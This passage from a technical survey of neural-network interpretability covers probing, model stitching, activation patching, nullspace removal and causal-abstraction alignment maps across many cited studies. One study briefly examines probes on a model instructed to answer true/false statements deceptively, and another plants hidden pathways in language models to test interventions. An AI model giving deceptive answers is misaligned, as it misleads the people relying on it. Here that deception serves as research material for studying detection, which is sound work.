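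Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were correct. The researchers tested three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, a version adjusted for length, and the probability that the model called the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's state after it had processed the question and answer together.

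The probe gave the highest K for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. When asked to check the answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

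A badly placed threshold cannot explain these results, because K compares answers to the same question and adding a constant to every score would not change it. The wording of the check may have contributed, since the model had to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters could almost completely reverse a 4B model's margin. That can't have happened in every setting here, because checking was the best external score in all of them.

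A more serious objection is that the probe was trained on 2,000 other questions with labelled answers, while the external scores had no training. A decoder trained on the output probabilities would be a fairer comparison. Taken literally, the definition even rules out hidden knowledge whenever the token probabilities identify the prompt, because some function of those probabilities could then reconstruct the state and apply the probe to it. That function would count as an external score with the same K. The 40% gap is therefore between a trained linear decoder and three particular ways of reading the output.

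For 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, but the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one. Gekhman and colleagues describe this as perfect knowledge that the model fails to express. However, the probe could rank the missing answer only because the researchers supplied it. The result shows that the model processes correct answers differently from incorrect ones when it reads them, but not that the correct answer could be found from a state computed from the question alone.

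Accuracy averaged 21.2% when the model generated its most likely token at each step, and 23.7% when the probe chose among the 1,000 samples. It rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the missing reference answers to the samples.

### Feeding one network's states to another

Later layers can also act as a decoder for states they did not receive in training. In model stitching, a researcher freezes the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, then trains a simple map, called a stitcher, between them. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the states of the two networks, s the stitcher, and h₂ the second network's later layers, which predict a label Y. If h₂(s(Z₁)) predicts Y well, Z₁ can take the place of Z₂.

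Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, connect this to V-usable information. Their family V contains h₂ and every combination of h₂ with an available stitcher. They prove that

I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, lowest loss of h₂(s(Z₁)) − loss of h₂(Z₂))

where the lowest loss is over all stitchers. Training a stitcher to minimise its loss therefore estimates the conditional usable information: how much better h₂ predicts from its own state than from a translated one.

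The example with two inputs is asymmetric. Suppose one network holds (a, b), the other holds ab, and both predict whether a equals b. The first network's later layers apply the two relu operations, and the second's multiply ab by a large weight. An affine stitcher can turn ab into (ab, 1), a pair whose members match exactly when a and b do, so the first network's later layers still predict perfectly. In the other direction, an affine stitcher would have to produce ab from a and b. The stitcher and the second network's later layers together do no better than a linear probe on (a, b), which has a loss of 1 bit. The conditional usable information is therefore close to 0 in one direction and close to 1 bit in the other.

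A stitcher with a hidden layer removes the asymmetry because it can compute ab. If the task is to predict a, no stitcher can translate ab into a usable replacement for (a, b), because a cannot be recovered from ab. Whether two states count as similar therefore depends on the direction of stitching, the task and the stitchers allowed.

Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other, so they recommend testing both and reporting the lower score. They also measured how much of one state's variance they could predict from the other using rotations, rotations plus uniform scaling, or any affine map. In every pair, the share rose with each larger family of maps. A larger family can never lower the share, but the comparison shows how much the measured similarity depends on the observer's capacity.

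"Conditional" has a different meaning here than in conditional probing, where the decoder sees both variables together. A predictor in Almudévar and Ortega's family reads either Z₂ or a translation of Z₁, but never both. A value of zero therefore means that Z₁ can replace Z₂, not that Z₂ adds nothing to Z₁. They claim the stronger conclusion for ideal decoders, but their proof infers it from equal losses, which is not enough. Suppose that two witnesses report a coin toss and each is independently wrong one time in four. Either report alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so one can replace the other. Both together leave 0.67 bits, so the second report still adds 0.14 bits.

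Successful stitching also does not show that two networks rely on the same features of the input. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers, and even did the same with clustered random noise. If each cluster of noise stands for one label, the theory predicts this result, because the noise then contains the label in a form that a simple map can extract. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, add that a stitcher trained on the task tends to produce states unlike those the later layers normally receive. They prefer stitchers that reproduce the second network's states as closely as possible.

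In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) return to which inputs a network treats as the same. They adjust random noise until it gives the first network nearly the same state as a real image does. The second network may respond to the two inputs very differently. They train the stitcher on these artificial inputs, using the second network's responses to them as targets, and test it on real images. If the two networks ignore different features, the stitcher learns the wrong responses and the score drops. With this method, networks trained to resist adversarial changes looked less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

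### The readout fallacy

The later layers can themselves be a powerful decoder. If the state is just a copy of the input (a, b), the next layers can compute ab and answer correctly. The network as a whole then separates equal from unequal inputs, but the layer with the copy has done none of the computation needed to separate them.

The corresponding mistake about probes is to conclude that a group of neurons computes something because a decoder can compute it from their activity. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) call this the readout fallacy in *When sufficiency is insufficient*. They asked whether networks represent a posterior, the probability of each value of an unknown quantity z given the input X. Orhan and Ma had trained a network to estimate z from two noisy cues, frozen its hidden layer, and built that layer into a larger network with a third cue. The larger network combined all three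 cues almost optimally, which seemed to require that the frozen layer represent how uncertain each estimate was. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" layer, which just passes on its input, would work equally well.

They therefore require a state r to be minimal as well as sufficient. It should contain what the input reveals about z and as little else as possible:

minimise I(X; r) subject to I(z; X | r) ≤ α

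where α is a small allowance for lost information. Because mutual information is hard to estimate and can be meaningless for deterministic networks, they trained one nonlinear probe to recover the posterior from the state and another to reconstruct the input. A probabilistic representation should allow the former but not the latter.

In the cue combination task, two groups of 50 simulated neurons responded to the same stimulus, and the strength of their responses varied from trial to trial. A network with 200 hidden units estimated the stimulus almost optimally, and the probe could recover the posterior from its states. But the other probe could reconstruct the input from these states about as well as from a copycat's. Smaller hidden layers didn't help. As Kalburge and Lengyel reduced the layer from 200 units to 6, performance fell considerably and the states lost information about uncertainty,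 even though four numbers would have been enough for this task.

They also trained recurrent networks to do the same task as a Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity by updating its estimate with each noisy observation. The networks had 13 hidden units for sequences of 40 observations, so they could not store everything. They tracked the quantity accurately and discarded some of the input, especially older observations, but less than an optimal filter does. The posterior was harder to recover from their states than from either a copycat with limited memory or the optimal filter, and this became harder during training. Kalburge and Lengyel conclude that good performance on such tasks does not generally produce probabilistic representations.

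### Is minimality too much to ask?

Requiring that the inputs be unrecoverable from the state is too strict a condition for knowledge. Someone who adds up a bill still knows the total if they also remember the prices. In the example with two inputs, the state (a, b, ab) fails the test because a and b can be recovered from it, even if the later layers read only ab. In that case, deleting a and b would make the state minimal without changing any of the network's answers.

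Transformers would rarely pass a strict test of minimality, because the last token's final state identifies the whole prompt. If the decoder used to reconstruct the input is unlimited, no such state could count as minimal for a fact that doesn't determine the whole prompt. A limited decoder avoids this problem, but the result then depends again on the researcher's choice of decoder. Kalburge and Lengyel accept that if only a very large probe can reconstruct the input, simpler circuits may be unable to use that information.

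They also recognise that discarding information can be unwise when a later task might need it, so they define a weaker standard, which a state meets if a linear readout can extract the posterior and leave the irrelevant information behind. The state (a, b, ab) would pass the equivalent test for whether a equals b. But in cue combination, the copycat also meets the weaker standard, because the log posterior is a linear function of the input. The standard is more useful in a harder task, where the network must estimate the sum of two stimuli. In that task, the trained network's posterior was easier to read linearly than the copycat's, but the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes was about the same as before training.

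Equivalence under downstream computation gives another result, because the cue combination network outputs only its estimate of z. Two states that lead to the same estimate count as equivalent, even if one is far more uncertain. By that standard, the network does not know how uncertain it is, although a probe may recover the uncertainty. The larger network with three cues needs the uncertainty to weigh the cues correctly, so its later layers must separate states that give the same output in the original network. The same frozen layer can therefore support knowledge of uncertainty in one network but not the other.

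Minimality is better suited to the narrower question of whether a layer has already computed the posterior or has only passed on the information needed to compute it. Even then, a layer may have done the computation and kept its inputs recoverable, as in the state (a, b, ab), which contains ab alongside a and b. To find out which part of such a state the later layers use, a researcher has to change one part at a time and see whether the output changes.

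## Interventions: testing whether decodable information is used

An intervention changes a state during a forward pass and then lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the output changes, something in the altered part of the state was affecting it. Most of the evidence comes from removing the directions that a decoder relies on and from copying part of a state from one run into another.

### Removing directions and copying states

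A linear probe reads a state along the direction of its weights. Let w be this direction, scaled to length 1. A researcher removes it by subtracting the state's component along w:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Every state then scores zero along w, so this probe can no longer tell them apart. Other directions may carry the same fact, so a common method called iterative nullspace projection repeats the removal:

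1. Train a linear probe to predict the fact from the states.
2. Remove the probe's directions from every state.
3. Train a new probe on the altered states, and keep going until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Run the later layers on the altered states and compare the outputs with the original ones.
5. Remove the same number of random directions instead, to see how much damage any removal of that size does.

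Copying is usually called activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a source input and a target input that differ in one respect, and saves the states. They then run the target again, but replace part i of its state at some layer with the same part from the source:

hᵢ(target) ← hᵢ(source)

Part i may be the vector at one position, a few coordinates, or the component along one direction. If copying part i moves the output towards the source's output, that part affects the output.

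In the earlier example, the state is (a, b, ab), and here the later layers answer "equal" if the third number is positive. Removing the first number changes no answers, so a is decodable but unused. Removing the third makes the score zero on every run, so the network can no longer separate equal inputs from unequal ones. Copying the third number from a run with unequal inputs into the run (+1, +1, +1) gives (+1, +1, −1) and changes the answer to "unequal". No input produces that state, which is a common difficulty with interventions.

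### Early evidence from language models

Two studies from 2020 provided early evidence that language-processing networks need not use what probes can decode from them. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested properties that never vary in the training data. A probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy from a network trained only on past-tense sentences, and with 82.9% accuracy from a network trained on the same number of ordinary sentences. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When a network trained on the full dataset started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

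That experiment changed the training data, whereas Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) changed the model's states. In *Amnesic Probing*, they used iterative nullspace projection to remove information from BERT's final layer. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. A probe could also detect where phrases begin (85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer), but removing this information left word prediction at 94%.

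In that test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT may use phrase boundaries a little. Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, but this is weak evidence because only six properties were tested.

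### Decodable but inert

A much smaller network allows a cleaner test, because researchers know what it has to compute. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could also decode how deeply nested a position was and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. The decoded values had correlations of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance with the true values.

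Removing the two directions most useful for decoding distance had no measurable effect on accuracy for closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners. Removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. When eight directions were removed, accuracy fell by 1.5 points for the most useful directions and 49 points for random ones. In harder versions of the task, Sharma and colleagues also blocked the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its partner. Accuracy fell by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked attention to a random position.

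The probe's directions did affect attention, however, which removing directions from the state had not revealed. Attention compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at others to determine which positions to draw on. When Sharma and colleagues removed eight of the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the share of attention going to the correct bracket fell by 0.78.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found a similar pattern in a network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a high-level and a low-level state. A linear probe on the final high-level state predicted with 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke the row rule. Removing such directions did no more damage than removing random ones, whereas setting the whole high-level state to zero at every step reduced accuracy by 19 points. For mazes, the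 validity of the proposed path could be decoded from either state with over 90% accuracy. But from the fourth step onwards, copying in the low-level state from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while copying in the high-level state had little effect until the last step.

In a larger model, the direction of a probe turned out to be active, but many of the features closest to it were not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when it had instructions to answer deceptively about whether statements were true. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a state as a sum of features. Each feature is a fixed direction dᵢ multiplied by an activation fᵢ, which is zero for most inputs. The score of a probe with weights w is then approximately

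w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the model was using it. Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of 16 features, chosen in different ways:

| How they chose the features | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both of the next two rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
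| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Steepest effect on the answer, by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's score three times as much as removing the shared features, but changed half as many answers. The features closest to the probe also made up more of the state's length (13.9% against 5.7%), so the size of the change does not explain the difference. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so it biased the model towards "False" without making it more truthful. The study is a good reason not to judge a feature by its angle to a probe, but it is not an example of a model ignoring a decodable fact.

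A state's position in the network can also prevent it from affecting the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in an image. The network divides each image into patches, assigns a token to each, and computes its answer from a separate summary token. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token with the corresponding one from an image with a different count did not change the answer. This is partly because nothing in an object's token can reach the summary token after the last attention module.

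The count could be decoded from the summary token by the middle layers, again with over 90% accuracy. But copying the token's representation changed the answer only when done in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that in earlier layers, attention may still be writing information from the objects into the summary token, which would overwrite the copied count.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, report a similar delay in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They generated 28 dialogues about planning research, in which the model played speakers at four levels of expertise, from school student to professor, without stating their credentials. A probe on the state just before the model's next turn identified the partner's level with 79% accuracy at layer 8 of 80, where guessing gives 25%. They then added the difference between two such states, one for each level of partner, and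 measured

E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

where each p is the confidence of a last-layer probe in the source's level. E was 0.01 for a patch at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. Random vectors of the same length produced no comparable rise, and patching at the last layer itself gave 1.01, close to the expected 1.

This does not establish that the model acts on expertise only later. The patch changed one position. The partner's messages remained available at others, so later attention could bring the original information back in. E also measures a probe's response rather than the model's reply.

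### Active but poorly decoded

Conversely, tokens in the middle layers of the counting network can change the answer even though probes cannot yet read the count from them accurately. Huang and Chang took an object that was present in both a two-object and a one-object image, and copied its middle-layer token from the first image into the second. This changed the answer from 1 to 2. They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, but with more objects the copied token often moved the answer only part of the way toward the first image's count. In one case, a token from an image with three objects raised the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

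The probe may be at fault for the poor decoding here. The training set had 750 of the 1,000 images, and each state has 768 numbers, so a linear probe could fit almost any labels on the training images and still do badly on new ones. The token may also affect the answer through something other than a count. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance (that a component matters) from causal role (what it does). Copying a whole token establishes only that the token matters, because all the information in it is copied together.

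The later layers of Okamoto and Sarti's network seem to be another example, because expertise was barely decodable by layer 40, where patches had almost their full effect. But that effect was measured with a probe for expertise at the last layer, and if such probes can barely decode expertise on new dialogues, it is unclear what a rise in their confidence means. Each layer also adds to the state it receives, so a difference introduced late tends to survive to the last layer. Late patches changed about one in three of the five most probable next tokens, yet the divergence between the full next-token distributions was only about 10⁻⁸, so the changes must have been among tokens with very little probability. The counting network is a more convincing case, because its answers changed.

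### Why an intervention may have no effect

A network may store the same fact in several components, so that removing one makes no difference. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the sum of two components is positive, and each component is −½ on the target input and +1 on the source. The target's sum is −1, so the answer is "no". Removing either component leaves −½, which still gives "no", but copying either one from the source makes the sum +½, which gives "yes". *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that for any number of components, from two up, there are cases where copying any one of them changes the decision but removing any one does not.

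Sharma and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in one of four small transformers they trained to match verbs to their subjects. Blocking the second layer's attention from verb to subject reduced the other three to chance accuracy. The fourth also routed some of the information through its first layer, and failed only when they blocked both routes. Hu and colleagues describe a parallel in mice, where activity that prepares a movement quickly recovers if researchers silence one side of a motor region but not if they silence both. They also note that later components of a language model can partly compensate for removed attention heads, by an amount that varies with the input.

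Removal can also be incomplete. In the state (a, b, ab), deleting the third number prevents any linear probe from recovering ab, but a later layer with ReLU units could recompute it from a and b. Elazar and colleagues saw something like this in BERT. After they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, linear probes on later layers recovered it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Removal from the final layer is a better test because only a single matrix that scores words comes after it.

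To measure how much survives, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, trained separate validation probes on unaltered states. If such a probe gives one of two possible values the probability p after a removal, they define its completeness as

1 − 2|p − ½|

which is 1 when the probe is undecided and 0 when it is certain. They also measured selectivity, here meaning how little the intervention changes other properties. The task was to choose a singular or plural verb, and these were the results for BERT's final layer:

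| Method | What it does to the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | Removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Reverses it | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Reverses it | 0.89 | 0.40 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one value a probability of about 83% on average. AlterRep uses the same linear probes as iterative nullspace projection, but pushes each state to the opposite side of their decision boundaries. This made BERT choose the wrong verb nearly every time, so a weak effect from removal alone would have been poor evidence that BERT ignores the subject's number. Canby and colleagues add that no real sentence has a subject without a number, so the validation probes may also misjudge states from which number has been removed. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*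 (2026) repeated the measurements on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and its own method reached perfect completeness, but its main comparison covers only methods that change a value, not methods that remove it.

The bracket networks may have the same problem. A probe could read the type of the matching bracket from their states with 100% accuracy, and the networks need this information to predict the closing bracket. But removing the probe's directions did far less damage than blocking attention. The output depends only on the final state, so that state must contain the bracket type, and the weak effect suggests that the removal left much of this information in place. The null results for depth and distance could have the same cause.

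### Why an output may change for the wrong reason

Interventions often create states that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with an example where the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, at distance √2 · r from the origin. They also measured departures from natural states in three common methods, including interventions that use sparse autoencoders.

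Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never do. The same departure can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another. Suppose that a unit after the state (a, b, c), where c is normally ab, computes

relu(a + b − c − 2)

and pushes the answer towards "unequal". The unit outputs 0 for all four natural states but 1 for (+1, +1, −1). Copying c could then change the answer even if the network never uses c on real inputs.

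Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways like this in GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were silent on all test prompts, so Liu and Chen could switch them off to check which of 1.4 million interventions depended on them. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", misleading successes were, if anything, closer to natural states than genuine ones. Distance to the nearest natural state identified the misleading successes with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

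Their own test forces later neurons back into their range on natural inputs and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test reached AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside that range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also compares whole patterns of activity did better in most of these cases, but not for pronouns in Qwen.

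Searching for an effective intervention makes the problem worse. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that copying along it produces the desired output. On the pronoun task, when the pathways were visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen, about 30% did for verb agreement when Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to carry the real mechanism from the search.

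### How far the results carry

The studies control for different problems:

| Study | Redundant copies | Incomplete removal | General damage from unusual states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | None in the main test | New linear probes fail after removal | Random directions |
| Huang and Chang | Several objects copied together in some tests | Not applicable, whole tokens replaced | None |
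| Sharma and colleagues | Both layers blocked, for verbs | Larger sets of directions | Random directions and attention links |
| Okamoto and Sarti | None | Not applicable, difference added | Random vectors |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Features removed in groups | Whole probe direction removed | Random features, valid answers, size of change |
| Rodrigues and Kang | Whole state set to zero | Whole state set to zero | Random directions |

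Together they make a strong case that decoding accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network uses information. The counting network's final tokens contain decodable information that the network doesn't use. This counterexample, though from a small network, is enough to refute the assumption that decodable information must be used, and it holds whatever the probe. The evidence that a network can use information that probes decode poorly is weaker, because a better probe might decode it well.

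These results don't show how often decodable information goes unused in large language models. The bracket and counting networks each learned one artificial task, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that retrieving a single matching token may favour one sharp attention link over computation spread across many components. The evidence linking internal states to output is weakest for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. The evidence is better for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, which did use the probe's direction.

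An intervention on one network can establish what that network uses, but another network that gives the same answers may use something else. For example, another bracket network, trained from a different random start, reached similar accuracy with the crucial attention in its first layer instead of its second.

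## Why causal tests also need a limit on the decoder

An intervention can show that part of a state affects the output. To claim that this part holds a particular variable, such as whether a equals b, a researcher also needs a translation between states and variables. In causal abstraction, a framework for testing such claims, a network implements an algorithm if, under some translation, changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network's state.

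### Comparing a network with an algorithm

The translation is an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns a state into the same number of new coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to each variable of the algorithm and then tests the match:

1. Run the network on a target input and a source input, and apply φ to both states.
2. Replace the target's coordinates for one variable with the source's.
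3. Apply φ⁻¹ and run the later layers on the result.
4. Run the algorithm on the target, but give the variable the value it has on the source.
5. Compare the two answers.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the answers agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the algorithm an exact abstraction of the network if the accuracy is 100%, and an approximate one if it is lower.

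In the example with two inputs, take the layer whose state is (a, b). The later layers compute relu(a + b) + relu(−a − b) − 1 and answer "equal" if the result is positive. Here are three algorithms for the same task, each with one stored variable:

- Store a, then compare it with b.
- Store whether a equals b, then output that.
- Store whether both inputs are +1, then answer "equal" if that is true or if both inputs are −1.

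There are 16 pairs of target and source. If the variable gets one coordinate, the best possible accuracies are:

| Stored variable | φ leaves the state as it is | φ is linear | φ is unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whether a equals b | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Whether both are +1 | 56% | 69% | 100% |

A linear map succeeds on the second algorithm by using a + b and a − b as coordinates. The later layers depend only on a + b, so copying that number from the source reproduces the source's answer. As in the readout fallacy, the layer itself is just a copy of the input.

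The unrestricted map φ is a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers. With the four states numbered 1 to 4, φ sends state i to (i, i). Copying the first coordinate from state j into state i gives (j, i), which no input produces when i and j differ. The researcher can therefore have φ⁻¹ send (j, i) to any unused point in the plane for which the later layers give the answer the algorithm requires. There are only 12 such mixtures and infinitely many points for each answer, so this works for all three algorithms.

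### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a similar construction works for neural networks in general. If φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five assumptions:

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | It leaves enough unused states | For text and digital images |
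| Different inputs give different states in every layer | Each state must determine all the variables | Almost surely for transformers with random weights, but not for every network |
| In every layer, some state makes each answer the clear winner | φ⁻¹ needs somewhere to send the mixtures | Usually, though a language model may have tokens it can never rank first |
| The network has room for the variables in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in each layer | The spare coordinates preserve information that an intervention overwrites | For most simple algorithms and large networks |
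| The network solves the task | Without an intervention, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out and the network's own answer stands | Only after successful training |

The theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs, including runs that had interventions themselves, but not interventions that set a coordinate to an arbitrary number.

The proof builds φ one layer at a time. It has to handle only countably many states, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give each state its own value in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the state, and therefore the input, so it also determines the variable assigned to that coordinate. An intervention mixes coordinates from different states. These mixtures are also countable, and φ⁻¹ maps each one to an unused state that leads to the required answer.

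The map therefore supplies the right behaviour under intervention, and building it requires complete knowledge of the algorithm and the later layers. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. They prove that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

### What trained maps can do

To test whether such maps can be learned, they trained alignment maps of increasing complexity. The simplest left the state's coordinates unchanged, the next applied a linear map, and the most complex were reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

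In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of vectors, and the network must output true if both pairs match or neither does. A small network trained on this task was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both equalities aligned much less well with the network's third layer than with earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the equalities had become harder to manipulate there. With nonlinear maps, alignment accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. On a network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% alignment accuracy in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

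For one algorithm, which stores the first vector and does all the comparisons at the end, every map's accuracy on new examples stayed near 50%. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it could not get above 55% even on the training data. They suspect the map was too small for the complicated function it needed to learn. The network's states differed for all the inputs they sampled, but states for inputs with the same two equality values could be extremely close together, which makes the first vector hard to recover.

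Another experiment used language models from the Pythia family and the task of indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores one yes-or-no variable, the order in which the names appear, and uses it to choose a name. With a trained nonlinear map, randomly initialised models of all four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters, gave the right answer under intervention on 100% of held-out sentences. Without intervention, they still could not do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

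The held-out sentences were new, but their names also appeared in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the random 410-million-parameter model, even with complex maps. The trained model still reached 100% with a nonlinear map and did reasonably well with a linear one. So the random model's perfect score seems to have depended on memorising names, much as a probe can memorise words in a control task.

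Simpler maps also became sufficient as training progressed. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was almost perfect at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialized one, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only at the end, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

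The most direct test used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. Let p, q and r each be true when two given vectors match. The rules "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first rule's variables in its second layer. With linear maps, that layer's alignment accuracy was perfect for the first rule and about 75% for the second. In a network trained on the second rule, accuracy was perfect for the second and about 65% for the first. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost vanished in both networks, so alignment accuracy no longer showed which algorithm a network had been trained to use.

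### The observer returns

A causal test needs no outside decoder when the claim names only a part of the state, such as one token's vector, because the network's own later layers produce the result. But a claim that the network uses the variable "a equals b" depends on which translations between the state and the variable are allowed. Sutter and colleagues include this dependence in their definition, in which an algorithm is a V-abstraction of a network if some map in the set V aligns the two. V has the same role here as in V-usable information, but it contains alignment maps instead of predictors.

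*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem to an older debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. A common reply was to require the mapping to respect cause and effect. The theorem is a stronger version of their argument because its mappings respect cause and effect, at least for the interventions it covers.

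### Would linear maps be enough?

The simplest limit is to allow only linear maps, as most work on causal abstraction does. Geiger and colleagues reason that if a variable is linearly decodable, a later part of the system can probably read it easily. They knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, but some small recurrent networks do. These networks use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position, and a linear map would not separate the two.

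Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. Suppose that the neuron's value g is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and that another number n makes the next verb plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. Now use the linear map

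φ(g, n) = (g, n − g)

The state for "man" becomes (−1, 0). Copying the first coordinate from "woman" gives (+1, 0), which φ⁻¹ maps back to g = +1 and n = +1, so the model produces a plural verb. Gender appears to control the verb only because the map ties g to n.

A rotation is a more restricted linear map, and here it could raise n only to 0, just short of plural. If the neuron recorded gender as −2 and +2, a rotation would work too. Sutter and colleagues prove a general version of this result for invertible linear maps, and another for rotations under stricter conditions. The rotation version requires one direction that separates the inputs, another that steers the output, and groups of inputs that are compact enough compared with the gap between them.

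Sutter and colleagues found both effects in real models. In Pythia-1B, a slightly extended rotation made the subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of map found a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. Changing this variable changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Researchers had seriously proposed such a variable, but removing the two dimensions it occupied lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model might have compensated for the loss, as they acknowledge, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Llama normally carries the one through those dimensions.

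Requiring linear maps therefore removes the extreme result, that everything implements everything, without guaranteeing that the variables found are real.

### Complexity, random networks and new inputs

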